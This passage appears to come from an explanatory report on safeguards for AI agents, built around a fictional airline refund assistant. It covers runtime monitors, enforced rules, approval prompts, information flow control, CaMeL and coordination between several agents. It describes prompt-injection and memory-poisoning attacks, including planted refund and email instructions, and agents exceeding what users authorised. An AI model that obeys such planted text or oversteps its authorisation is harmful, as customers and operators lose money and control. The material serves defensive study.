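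It uses a Markov chain, a model with a fixed probability of moving from each state to the next. Experts first choose the yes-or-no facts that define the states, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. The software then counts how often the agent moved between the states in recorded runs. During a new run, it calculates the probability of never reaching an unsafe state and steps in if that falls below a chosen threshold.

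The airline's double refund can serve as a small example. Suppose the records cover 320 refunds, with these invented counts:

| Current state | Next state | Count | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat cancelled | Paid once and confirmed (safe end) | 288 | 0.90 |
| Seat cancelled | Confirmation late | 32 | 0.10 |
| Confirmation late | Paid once and confirmed (safe end) | 28 | 0.70 |
| Confirmation late | Confirmation still late | 8 | 0.20 |
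| Confirmation late | Paid twice (unsafe end) | 4 | 0.10 |

Let *u* be the probability of an eventual double payment once the confirmation is late. At the next step, the airline pays twice with probability 0.10, or the confirmation stays late with probability 0.20 and the same risk arises again. This gives *u* = 0.10 + 0.20*u*, so *u* = 0.125. When the seat is cancelled, the risk is 0.10 × 0.125 = 0.0125. The monitor steps in if the chance of staying safe is below 90%. It does nothing when the seat is cancelled, because that chance is 98.75%, but it steps in when the confirmation is late, because the chance is then 87.5%.

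Pro2Guard normally adds one to the count of each possible move so that unseen events do not get a probability of zero. Here, that would raise the risk after a late confirmation from 12.5% to 14.7%. That difference shows how uncertain the estimate is with so few cases.

For this particular harm, the airline is better off with rule 5, which blocks a second payment outright. A forecast is more useful when no single action is forbidden, as with the stove. Pro2Guard's developers tested it on simulated household tasks:

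| What the monitor did | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stopped the agent below a 50% chance of staying safe | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stopped the agent below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warned the agent below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting made the robot safe mostly by preventing it from working. Warnings left the robot much more useful, but the agent could ignore them. In separate driving tests, the monitor raised no false alarms at a threshold of 30%, but at 70% it raised a false alarm in every safe scenario.

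The chain's estimate also depends only on the current state, so it will be wrong if late confirmations are far more dangerous after a system update and the states do not record the update. The developers used 30 recorded runs per task, but their formal accuracy guarantee for household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000.

### How many requirements can software enforce?

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined the limits of fixed rules. They call these rules symbolic guardrails, in contrast to guard models, which judge each case and can make mistakes.

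In a review of 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security, 61% gave the agent no safety or security requirements. Another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" without defining the word. Only seven had rules precise enough to check.

Hong and colleagues then studied three sets of requirements in detail, one for each of three benchmarks. τ²-Bench, the successor to *τ-bench*, includes an airline assistant, and CAR-bench tests an in-car voice assistant. MedAgentBench tests an assistant for medical records but had no suitable policy, so they had language models generate one, partly through an automated version of the hazard analysis method STPA.

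| Benchmark | Requirements that software could enforce |
|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (airline) | 42 of 51 |
| CAR-bench | 17 of 18 |
| MedAgentBench | 34 of 57 |
| Total | 93 of 126 (74%) |

Of these 93 requirements, 88 needed only simple measures. The most common was a check inside the tool, such as comparing the customer's identity with the name on the ticket before cancelling it. Other simple measures were fixed request formats, confirmation screens and prewritten replies. The remaining five needed rules about the order of actions or where data may go.

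Many of these checks are standard in ordinary software, yet the benchmarks often left them out. For example, the airline's cancellation tool did not check whether the customer had already taken the flight.

Finally, Hong and colleagues ran agents with and without the guardrails. The model received the full written policy in both cases.

| Benchmark and model | Runs with a violation, without and with guardrails | Tasks completed, without and with guardrails | p-value for completion |
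|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, GPT-4o | 52% / 0% | 36% / 48% | 0.18 |
| τ²-Bench, GPT-5 | 20% / 0% | 68% / 70% | 1.00 |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% / 0% | 59% / 72% | below 0.01 |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% / 0% | 59% / 67% | below 0.01 |
| MedAgentBench with hostile users, GPT-5 | 62% / 0% | Not measured | – |

The zeros follow from the design, because the software rejects any call that breaks an enforced rule. A violation of such a rule can occur only if the code has a bug. The zeros do not cover the requirements that software could not enforce. For the medical assistant, Hong and colleagues also implemented only 23 of the 34 enforceable requirements, mostly because the others needed medical expertise.

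The main experimental result is the effect on completed tasks. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the guardrails had no effect. The airline results are compatible with no change, while the improvements on the other two benchmarks are unlikely to be due to chance. The medical result depends on which agent the guarded one is compared with. With the benchmark's original general-purpose web tools, the agent broke rules in 39% of runs, or 78% with hostile users, but completed 64% of tasks. The guarded agent completed 67%, which is not clearly better.

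Hong and colleagues suggest that the guardrails helped because a blocked agent received an explanation and could try again. Without guardrails, the agent might carry out the wrong action and treat the task as finished. The airline's monitor also returns reasons, so it may help in the same way. Newer models probably break fewer rules without help, but the enforced rules would still cover the cases those models get wrong.

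The 74% figure applies to narrow assistants that already had precise written rules. None of the benchmarks for general-purpose agents had precise rules that applied across tasks. The share would probably be lower for an agent that can browse the web and run any program.

### Where fixed rules run out

The requirements that software could not enforce were mostly about tone, invented facts, the order of a conversation and common sense. For example, the airline policy says the agent should not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and "I think you owe me something for this" might count as asking. Hong and colleagues point out that a developer could unlock the compensation tool only when a customer types the exact word "compensation". Software can enforce that rule, but it would fail customers who ask politely using different words.

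The instruction "Do not share sensitive data" is hard to translate into a fixed rule for the same reason. Hong and colleagues tried to infer the privacy rules behind a benchmark for sales assistants from its expected answers. In one task, the agent had to refuse on privacy grounds to say whether a sales lead was qualified, but in another it had to answer a nearly identical question. No single rule could satisfy both tasks, so the difficulty came from the benchmark's inconsistent idea of privacy as well as from translating it into rules.

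Tasks also change while they run. Parkinson and colleagues' coding assistant may at first need only to read one project, then write code to fix a failing build, then open another project. A policy that allows all three steps from the start is too broad for the first, but one that allows only the first will interrupt the user later. Progent partly addresses this by distinguishing narrowing from expansion, but someone still has to decide which expansions are legitimate.

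Having a model translate written policies into rules saves work, but the rules can be wrong or incomplete. In the AgentSpec tests, rules written by OpenAI's o1 model for the household robot were right 95.6% of the time when they flagged something, but they missed about 29% of the hazards. Newer models would probably do better. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that people also make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that Progent's protection depends on those policies being correct and complete.

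A formal check with a solver can prove that a new policy is no broader than the old one, but it cannot prove that either policy matches what the airline meant. To test a policy for that, the airline could run last year's refunds through it and have the payments team examine every decision that differs from the one staff made.

### Which actions need a person?

OpenAI trained its ChatGPT agent to ask the user before taking actions that affect the outside world, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. Anthropic's default rules for Claude Code block actions such as permanently deleting data, sending data outside the company, turning off security logs or changing shared systems. Mistakes in these actions are hard to reverse or affect people who never agreed to the action.

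The airline should also ask a person when software lacks the facts to decide, as with a letter about a death in the family. It does not need approval to look up a baggage rule or pay a small refund that meets every condition in the policy.

The right person to ask depends on the action. The customer can confirm which ticket she wants to cancel, which protects her from the assistant's mistakes. Staff must approve any exception to the airline's rules, because asking the customer to approve it wouldn't stop a fraudster.

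OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports how often the agent asked for approval when it was supposed to. It asked in 91% of all relevant cases, which OpenAI considers an underestimate because of flaws in the test. It asked every time for financial transactions and permission changes, and 99.9% of the time for high-stakes messages. These rates are good for trained behavior, but a reference monitor could require approval even when the model doesn't ask for it. The figures also don't show whether people responded well when asked.

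### Do people read the prompts?

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's first account of its automatic mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most commands are safe. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they examine some requests more closely than others.

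Anthropic then tested this with 1,053 paid testers in a prepared coding environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced one ordinary permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Only 143, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier, a guard model that judges each command, blocked 89% of the same commands.

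The study has limits. Anthropic was promoting the classifier, and the testers had less to lose because they were not working on their own projects. Users protecting their own files might do better. Still, the gap is large, and the decline over a session fits with people no longer reading.

The results also show that an inattentive person adds little as a second layer. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught only six of those, so using both would have left 110 dangerous commands undetected. A person who saw only a few doubtful cases would probably catch more.

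Frequent approval prompts weaken attention partly because approving is nearly always right. If one refund request in 200 should be refused, an employee who approves everything without reading is correct 99.5% of the time and finishes sooner. The employee learns which approval was wrong much later, if ever.

Frequent prompts also encourage people to turn them off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Almost half of active command-line users had written a standing rule to approve certain commands, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything.

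### Asking less often

The simplest way to reduce approval prompts is to skip them for actions that can do little harm. In automatic mode, Claude Code lets the agent read files without a check. It also allows edits inside the user's project, because the user can review and reverse them later. A classifier checks most other actions. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over.

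This saves a lot of attention but carries some risk. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly counted the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" some work does not authorise the agent to overwrite the work's history. Rule 3 of the refund policy avoids this error by requiring a confirmation that names the ticket and the amount. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

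Another approach is to ask the person to approve a whole plan at once instead of each step. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people can assess a plan as a whole. The assistant could show the bereaved customer the cancellation, the refund amount and the card on one screen. The monitor would then allow only what was shown on that screen.

Parkinson and colleagues propose giving the agent a budget for extra permissions. The agent starts with a few basic permissions and can borrow others for a short time without asking, within an outer limit set by its owner. Each borrowed permission uses up some of the budget. Powerful permissions use up more, as do those that bring the agent closer to a forbidden combination, such as reading untrusted text, holding private data and being able to send messages outside. The agent asks its owner only when the budget runs out, in a single request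 for everything it still needs. Parkinson and colleagues have not tested the idea, and they leave open whether a model would use its budget sensibly.

When the airline does ask staff to approve an action, they need to see the evidence for it. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its classifier so that they can't influence what it approves. Staff need some explanation, but it should come with the booking record, the current fare rule and the customer's documents, all taken directly from the airline's systems. If they saw only the assistant's summary, they couldn't check whether it was accurate.

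## Why does data have to be governed in every part of the system?

Staff check the booking record, fare rule and documents before approving a refund. These are useful only if they are accurate, and the airline holds several copies of each. The fare rule is on the website, in the search index and in the log of every conversation that used it. A customer's letter goes into the claim file, the inputs to the model and the guard model, and the log. An error in one copy can spread to the others. The airline's duties, such as deleting the letter when the customer asks, can also apply to every copy.

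Software engineers call a requirement like this a cross-cutting concern, because no single component can meet it. In 2022, Lu and colleagues described responsible AI as a set of issues that often cut across many components and the whole engineering lifecycle. Such concerns are unusually dense in agents. According to *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a single call to a language model involves security, cost, reliability, logging and safety at once.

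### One passenger's record after a deletion request

Suppose the bereaved customer has received her refund and asks the airline to delete everything it holds about her father's death. Suppose also that the airline reuses old conversations for search, testing and training. Her story could then remain in all of these places:

| Place | What remains there | What the airline has to do |
|---|---|---|
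| Claim file | Her letter and the death certificate | Delete them, unless a law requires the airline to keep them |
| Payment records | A refund marked "bereavement" | Keep the payment but remove the reason, if the law allows it |
| Conversation store | Her messages | Delete them |
| Assistant's memory | A note that her father died in May | Delete the note and any summary made from it |
| Search index | Passages from her case, and the lists of numbers that represent them | Remove both, and the source file too |
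| Logs | Model inputs, tool results and the guard model's judgments | Delete or mask her details |
| Staff approval queue | The case as the employee saw it | Delete the copy |
| Test set | Her conversation, reused as a bereavement test | Replace it with an invented case |
| Archives and backups | Earlier versions of all the above | Delete them, or repeat the deletion after any restoration |
| Outside companies | Text sent to the model's provider or an email service | Pass on the request and obtain confirmation |
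| Trained model | Traces of her messages in the model's parameters | Retrain without them, or stop using the model |

The order of deletion matters. If the airline removes her case from the search index but leaves the source file, the next rebuild of the index will restore the case. The case can also return if the assistant regenerates its memory from old conversations.

To find the copies, the airline needs provenance, a record of where each piece of data came from and what was done to it. Suppose her conversation has the number 5512. Software attaches that number to anything it makes from the conversation, such as a memory note or a test case. A deletion program can then follow the links from 5512 to all of these items. The program will miss a copy of her message that an employee pastes into a spreadsheet without the number. Deletion is also harder when a model condenses 200 conversations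 into one summary, because the airline has to delete the whole summary and rebuild it from the other 199.

Good record-keeping can make deletion harder. *RAGOps* (Xu, Weytjens and colleagues, 2025) recommends archiving old versions of documents instead of deleting them, so that a team can undo a bad update, and logging the inputs and outputs of every component. Both practices help staff trace a wrong answer, but they also create more copies of the customer's letter. The airline could archive its fare rules indefinitely and delete customer documents after a fixed period.

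The last row of the table is the hardest to deal with, because nobody can look up one customer's record in a model's parameters and erase it. This is a good reason to supply personal data through retrieval and leave it out of training.

### How faults in data spread

The best-known study of how data faults spread, *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021), predates today's agents. It draws on interviews with 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa who worked on systems for purposes such as detecting cancer, landslides and poaching. The study found that 92% of them had experienced at least one "data cascade", a chain of harmful effects that starts with a problem in the data, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project.

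| Cause | Share of practitioners | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with a changing physical world | 54.7% | Bad weather moved traffic cameras, and the system no longer detected violations |
| Too little knowledge of the field | 43.4% | A model predicted the wrong poaching sites because its data lacked most past attacks |
| Conflicting rewards | 32.1% | Partners who collected the data had different incentives from the developers |
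| Poor documentation between organisations | 20.8% | Teams threw away part or all of a dataset |

Some cascades took two to three years to appear, usually after the system was in use. The developers had tracked the model's accuracy, which did not directly reveal faults in the data.

The percentages come from practitioners' own accounts, and the researchers recruited partly through personal contacts, so the figures are weak evidence of how common cascades are elsewhere. The systems were also mostly models trained for one task. An airline that buys a ready-made language model avoids many of those training problems, but it still has to maintain its own fare pages, customer notes and test cases. A fault in any of these can affect customers within minutes, because the assistant reads them during each conversation.

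### Two lifecycles for one assistant

Xu and colleagues divide the upkeep of a retrieval system into two lifecycles. One covers the software that handles questions, which developers plan, build, test, release, deploy and monitor, using what they learn in the next version. The other covers the documents, which may change every day while the software stays the same. A change to the documents can therefore cause an assistant that passed all its tests to start giving wrong answers.

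When the airline publishes a new bereavement rule, the data lifecycle would work like this:

1. Software collects the new page and converts it to plain text.
2. It checks that the page is readable, complete, current, consistent with other pages and not a duplicate. Here it finds that last year's page gives a different deadline.
3. It archives the old page and stores the new one in a central collection, together with its date and access rights.
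4. It updates the search index, which includes removing the old passages.
5. The team tests the search alone and then the whole assistant.
6. The team compares customers' real questions with the test questions. If too few are similar (Xu and colleagues suggest a threshold of 85%), it adds new tests.

The fourth step would have prevented the assistant from using last year's page. These checks are much harder for sources the assistant consults live, such as another airline's website, because checking every page during a conversation would take too long.

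*RAGOps* is a framework with two case studies, a tax assistant and a search tool for scientists. Xu and colleagues do not measure whether teams that follow the framework make fewer mistakes, but it is still a useful list of the jobs needed after release.

### When the assistant's memory is wrong

Memory needs the same checks, but it is harder to govern because the assistant writes some of it. In the tax case study, a professional can report a mistake in a recommendation, and the assistant stores the correction and applies it to similar cases. This helps every later user unless the correction is wrong, in which case they all get the same mistake.

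An attacker could plant false information in an assistant's memory. Suppose a fraudster tells an airline's assistant that head office no longer requires proof for bereavement claims, and the assistant saves this as a lesson. Even if the fraudster gets no refund, the assistant may retrieve the note weeks later while helping another customer and advise her to skip the documents. The input filter finds nothing wrong with her message because the harmful text is already stored in the system.

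The damage from a false note in memory depends on how many conversations use it. An error about one customer's seat preference affects only that person, but an error about the refund rules could affect thousands. The airline can limit the damage by storing each note with its author, its date and the customer it concerns. Notes from one customer's conversation should reach other customers only after an employee has reviewed them. The agent should look up facts that the airline keeps elsewhere, such as fare conditions, in the booking database each time.

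The tax assistant handles disputed advice more safely. When a professional challenges a recommendation, the assistant logs the challenge and flags it for tax experts to review. Corrections could go through the same review before they enter memory.

### Turning data requirements into tests

Written rules about data are easy to ignore while a team is building the product. In *Data-Centric Governance*, McGregor and Hostetler (2023) propose expressing each requirement as a dataset and an automatic test that runs after every change. For instance, a fairness requirement might become a set of cases sorted by demographic group and a test that checks that error rates do not differ significantly between groups.

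Two fictional companies illustrate the difference. One builds the sorted dataset and tests for unequal error rates. The other only checks that its model does not receive sensitive data such as race. It overlooks that the model receives each user's location, which is correlated with those characteristics, and it releases an unfair product.

To test deletion, the airline could invent a passenger whose father kept "eleven copper herons", a phrase that appears nowhere else. Testers would file a bereavement claim for her, request deletion and then search every data store for the phrase. They would also ask the assistant about her in other words, because a summary might retell the story without the phrase. The test is easy to repeat, but testers can search only the stores they know about.

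Teams need realistic data before release, but the most realistic data comes from use after release. McGregor and Hostetler call this the data paradox. They suggest starting with a narrow product and widening it as real data arrives. The airline could begin with refundable tickets and add bereavement claims later. But deletion duties still apply to real conversations that enter the test set, which is another reason to replace those conversations with invented cases.

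### What is missing between documentation and execution

*RAIDS* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies already have many useful records, including provenance, data documentation and audit results, but that these "often sit beside execution". For example, a document might record that a fare page has expired while the assistant keeps using the page, because no component reads that record before answering.

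They propose a "responsibility contract" for every operation on data. Besides its output, each operation would return three kinds of information:

- Support: how well the evidence backs the output.
- Constraint: whether the output and the steps that produced it comply with the relevant rules.
- Actionability: what the system may do next, such as answer, add a warning, ask a person or refuse.

A search for the bereavement rule would then return the page with a note that it expired in December and conflicts with a newer page, and an instruction to fetch the newer one. Later steps would also receive this information, so the system could not present a reply based on the old page as reliable.

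*RAIDS* is a research agenda with no working system. It leaves open how software would calculate "support" for a paragraph that a model wrote from six documents, or how to combine the support for several such paragraphs. Researchers have tested a narrower version of the idea on agents. It attaches simple labels to data and uses them to decide which actions may run.

### How information flow control works

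Information flow control means labelling data by source and sensitivity and enforcing rules on where it may go. Computer scientists developed it in the 1970s for ordinary programs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) adapts it to agents.

A label can record two things: who could have written the data, which affects how far the system should trust it, and who may read it. When a model produces text from several inputs, software has to label the result. It usually cannot tell which inputs influenced which words, so it assumes that all of them did. If the inputs have writers *W*₁, *W*₂ and *W*₃ and permitted readers *R*₁, *R*₂ and *R*₃, the output gets:

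writers = *W*₁ ∪ *W*₂ ∪ *W*₃

readers = *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂ ∩ *R*₃

Anyone who could have written one of the inputs could have influenced the output, so the output's set of possible writers is the union of the inputs' writers. Its set of permitted readers is the intersection of the inputs' readers, because a reader needs permission for every input. The output therefore carries every restriction on its inputs.

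Suppose the assistant summarises a bereavement claim on a ticket booked through a travel agency:

| Data | Possible writers | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Fare rules | Airline | Customer, agency, airline |
| Remarks on the booking | Agency | Customer, agency, airline |
| Customer's letter | Customer | Customer, airline |
| Model's summary | Airline, agency, customer | Customer, airline |

Before each tool call, software compares the labels with the policy. Costa and colleagues use two main rules. The confidentiality rule lets a message go only to people permitted to read everything in it, so the assistant cannot email this summary to the agency. The trusted-action rule forbids basing the decision to take an important action on untrusted data. If the airline does not trust the agency's remarks, the assistant cannot request a refund after reading them.

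The confidentiality rule limits what an attacker can steal, but it does not by itself stop prompt injection, because a planted instruction could still trigger a harmful action that reveals nothing.

### How labels accumulate until they block useful work

The summary's label might be much too strict. If the model wrote only "The baggage allowance is 23 kg", the assistant still couldn't send that sentence to the agency, even though it contains nothing private.

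The problem gets worse as a conversation goes on, because everything the model has read stays in its input. Suppose a customer wants a refund on a refundable ticket. The airline trusts her to say what she wants, so her messages do not make the conversation untrusted.

| What enters the conversation | Conversation's label | Can the assistant request a refund? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer asks for a refund | Trusted | Yes |
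| Fare rules | Trusted | Yes |
| Booking with the agency's remark "vegetarian meal" | Untrusted | No |
| Customer confirms the refund | Untrusted | No |
| Customer asks to change her meal instead | Untrusted | No, and the meal change is blocked too |

The remark is harmless and has nothing to do with the refund, but no later step can restore the trusted label. Researchers call this label creep. *APPA* (2026) includes a formal proof that, under its rules, a run's label can only become stricter until it stops changing.

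Costa and colleagues measured the loss in task completion on the AgentDojo benchmark, with GPT-4o as the model. The "basic agent" below puts every tool result straight into the model's input. FIDES, their improved design, keeps untrusted results out of that input where possible. The figures are the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

| Tasks | Basic agent, no policy | Basic agent, policy enforced | FIDES, policy enforced |
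|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

The policy only slightly reduced the basic agent's performance on travel tasks, because many travel tools could still run on untrusted data. FIDES did worse on these tasks because GPT-4o struggled to use FIDES's extra features. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

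The policy reduced the number of successful attacks on the basic agent from 152 to zero. However, Costa and colleagues had marked as untrusted every data field that the benchmark's attacks used, so the result shows that the method works when the labels are right. An airline that forgot to mark the remarks field as untrusted would get no protection from attacks planted there.

Part of the measured performance loss may also come from an uneven comparison. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that such tests compare a protected agent working alone with an unprotected agent that may do anything. But many companies make an unprotected agent ask a person before every important action. Even basic information flow control reduced these requests by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering the completion rate.

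### How far system design can help

FIDES avoids some label creep by storing the untrusted remark in a variable. The model can pass the variable to a tool without reading its contents, so the conversation stays trusted.

Dividing work between agents helps too, since one agent's input does not automatically affect the others. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated thousands of tasks on different arrangements of agents and counted the tool calls that ran with a sensitive label or introduced one. Labels spread less when agents could message each other directly than when messages passed through intermediaries, because each intermediary picked up the label too. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents also reduced the spread in every arrangement. The airline could let one agent read death certificates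 and keep the certificates away from the agent that answers baggage questions.

Direct links between agents add work because someone has to monitor them. Five agents that can all contact one another have 10 links, and 20 agents have 190.

Gregory and colleagues conclude that design cannot prevent the loss completely. This follows partly from their assumption that labels are never relaxed. The simulation also used no language models, and it counted a labelled call as a loss even if a real policy would have allowed it. The results are therefore better evidence about which arrangements help than about how much work a company would lose.

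### Declassification and endorsement

To undo label creep, someone has to relax a label deliberately. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* distinguishes two ways to do this. Declassification permits a specified release of sensitive information, and endorsement lets selected untrusted data count as trusted for a defined purpose.

A declassification rule should cover what the system releases, who may release it, where and when. *Agent libOS* (2026) takes these four questions from earlier security research. At the airline, the rule might let the claims team tell the travel agency that a refund went through, but not why, and only through its usual mailbox and after payment.

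Endorsement can greatly reduce the number of actions a user has to approve. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, a user asks an agent to complete ten tasks listed in an email. If the agent reads the email without endorsement, the conversation becomes untrusted and the user has to approve ten actions. If the user endorses the email first, that is the only decision they have to make. Kolluri and colleagues' agent, Prudentia, chooses between these options and asked for human help up to 1.9 times less often than FIDES. They left out declassification because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation.

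Those results assume that the person approves every request and nobody is attacking the system. A careless endorsement is more dangerous than a careless approval, because an instruction planted in the email would count as trusted for all ten tasks. Most testers in Anthropic's study approved a plainly dangerous command, so the airline should show staff the exact text they are endorsing and limit what the endorsement allows.

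FIDES can also limit how much untrusted data gets through. A separate model with no tools reads the customer's letter and may answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether the letter reports a death. One word is too short to carry a planted instruction, so a policy might accept it. But a forged letter would also produce a "yes", which could be worth €380 at the airline.

Other researchers try to make the labels more precise. *GIF* (2026) presents a method that estimates how strongly each labelled part of the input influenced the output. Another component, which may be a language model, then decides whether to allow the action. This could lift the restriction on the harmless sentence about baggage, but it brings back the risk of a wrong judgment. In *Agent libOS*, which is more cautious, a classifier can block an action or refer it to a person but can never authorise one.

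### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", in 2025. The design builds on the programmer Simon Willison's idea of dividing an agent between two models. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program. A quarantined model reads untrusted data but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program.

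Suppose a customer asks the assistant to email her a summary of the remarks on her booking. The plan might be:

```
booking = look_up_booking(ticket)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this", booking.remarks)
send_email(to=customer_address, text=summary)
```

A fraudster has written in the remarks that the assistant should refund €900 to a new card. The quarantined model may treat this as a genuine instruction, but it cannot call the refund tool and the plan contains no refund, so the fraudster can at most corrupt the summary.

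Separation alone is not enough if the plan uses a value from untrusted data in an action. If the customer asks the assistant to write to "the agency named in the remarks", the fraudster can insert his own address. The plan then runs as written and sends him the email. CaMeL therefore also labels each value. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the labels record where the value came from and who may read it, and the interpreter checks them before each tool call. Here it would find that the fraudster's address does not belong to a permitted reader.

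Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that the original system completed 67% of tasks on AgentDojo. They also list several weaknesses. Like Progent, CaMeL does not protect against a dishonest user, so the airline's own refund policy still has to apply. Using two models adds cost and delay. The final answer may also repeat a planted instruction, which the person reading it might follow.

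Private information can also leak through the plan's decisions. For example, the plan might email the travel agency only if the customer's letter mentions a death. The agency could then infer the death from receiving the email, even if it says just "please hold this booking". *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) includes machine-checked proofs about a plan of this general kind. In one example, the labels block every forbidden email whatever the quarantined model answers. An attacker who can see the contents of the refused requests may still learn something private, while one who sees only which tool was refused learns nothing. Labels that follow data but ignore decisions are therefore not enough for every plan. CaMeL has a strict mode that also labels decisions, but the proofs do not cover it.

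### Newer tests of CaMeL

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with newer models and in systems where one agent gives tasks to others. On 112 industrial tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. The planning model has to write its program before it sees any results, so the researchers also had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance.

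The protection also had a gap. In one test, a database agent retrieved information about job applicants that contained a planted instruction to email the information to an outsider. The coordinating agent put a summary of that information into its request to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the planted instruction and added the email to its plan. Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules, but the "untrusted" label was lost as the information passed between them.

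Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The receiving agent's planning model receives the instructions but not the data, and the data keeps its labels. Across the five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

Most of that improvement came from two older models. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack and Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%, so this benchmark can show little benefit for the strongest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt their text have succeeded against every leading model tested. They ran CaMeL without data policies, so the results test the separation of plan and data but not whether the labels prevent leaks.

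For the airline, CaMeL suits requests whose steps are known in advance, such as a standard refund. It is much less suited to open-ended requests, because an assistant that must read a letter before deciding what to do cannot write its whole plan first.

### Does a concern that belongs to everyone belong to no one?

If every component has to protect data, each team may assume that another team is doing it. The data cascades study supports this worry, since practitioners described data work as slow and hard to track, while work on models brought publications and jobs. Google Research's *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* adds that data work often involves several teams, such as database, legal and licensing. At the airline, the database team could delete the customer's booking notes and close the request even though her letter is still in the test set.

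McGregor and Hostetler divide the work between a data team, which decides what data to collect and how, and a verification team, which ensures that evaluations are sound. The developers never see the final test data, so they cannot tune the product to it. The two teams have separate roles but share responsibility for keeping the data up to date. In one of their fictional examples, the data team considers its work finished at release, and the product gets worse on newer phones.

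One technical answer is to build each protection once and apply it everywhere, as *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* recommends for concerns of this kind. The airline could require every component to read and write customer data through one shared service that attaches labels, records provenance and carries out deletions. One team would maintain the service, and any correction would reach every component at once, but so would any fault. The service would also have no control over copies made outside it, and its maintainers could not decide by themselves how long to keep a death certificate.

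The objection is therefore right about shared responsibility without a named owner, but it does not show that one team must do all the work. The airline's customer data manager could be accountable for ensuring that every deletion request is completed. She would keep the list of stores and run the test with the invented passenger, and the owner of each store would confirm the deletion there. She would also need the authority to stop a release that adds a store without a way to delete from it. Otherwise she would be accountable for copies that other teams can create faster than she can find them.

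## What changes when several agents work together?

An airline could replace its single assistant with a team: one agent to read bereavement claims, one to rebook passengers and one to pay refunds. Each would need fewer permissions, and they could work at the same time. Teams can also find things that separate agents miss. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws and found 266, while agents working separately found 21. These totals overstate the team's advantage, because it used about four times as many tokens and searched more of the code. In the code that both searched, the cost per flaw was similar. Still, both found only 12 of the same flaws.

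Teams of agents also fail in ways that no check on a single agent can catch. Such a check covers only one agent's request and the facts available to it, but the harm may depend on what another agent does at the same time, or on a task that nobody assigned to any agent. The loss of the "untrusted" label between two agents, each protected by CaMeL, was one such failure.

### Two permitted purchases that break a budget

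*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives a minimal case in which two agents share a budget of $100,000. Agent A may spend $45,000 or nothing, agent B may spend $60,000 or nothing, and neither knows what the other is doing. If both spend, they exceed the budget by $5,000.

1. Agent A compares its $45,000 purchase with the budget, and the purchase passes.
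2. Before anyone records A's payment, agent B compares its $60,000 purchase with the budget, and that passes too.
3. Both agents pay. They have spent $105,000, which is $5,000 too much.

Two agents that share a budget can overspend it if each checks the balance before the other pays. Database researchers call this write skew. A tester who ran either agent alone would not see it. A shared log would not prevent it, because the overspend appears in the log only after both payments.

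Sterling's remedy is a coordinator, software that tracks the whole budget and is the only part of the system able to change it. The agents propose purchases, and the coordinator handles the proposals one at a time. If A's arrives first, the coordinator approves it and $55,000 remains. It then refuses B's $60,000 purchase and records which rule it would have broken. If B's arrives first, the coordinator refuses A's instead. Spending stays within the budget either way, but an organisation that cares more about one of the purchases needs a further rule to give it priority.

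Sterling proves that no sequence of proposals can break a rule the coordinator checks, even if the agents are faulty or an attacker has manipulated them. As with the refund monitor, the proof does not show that the rule is right.

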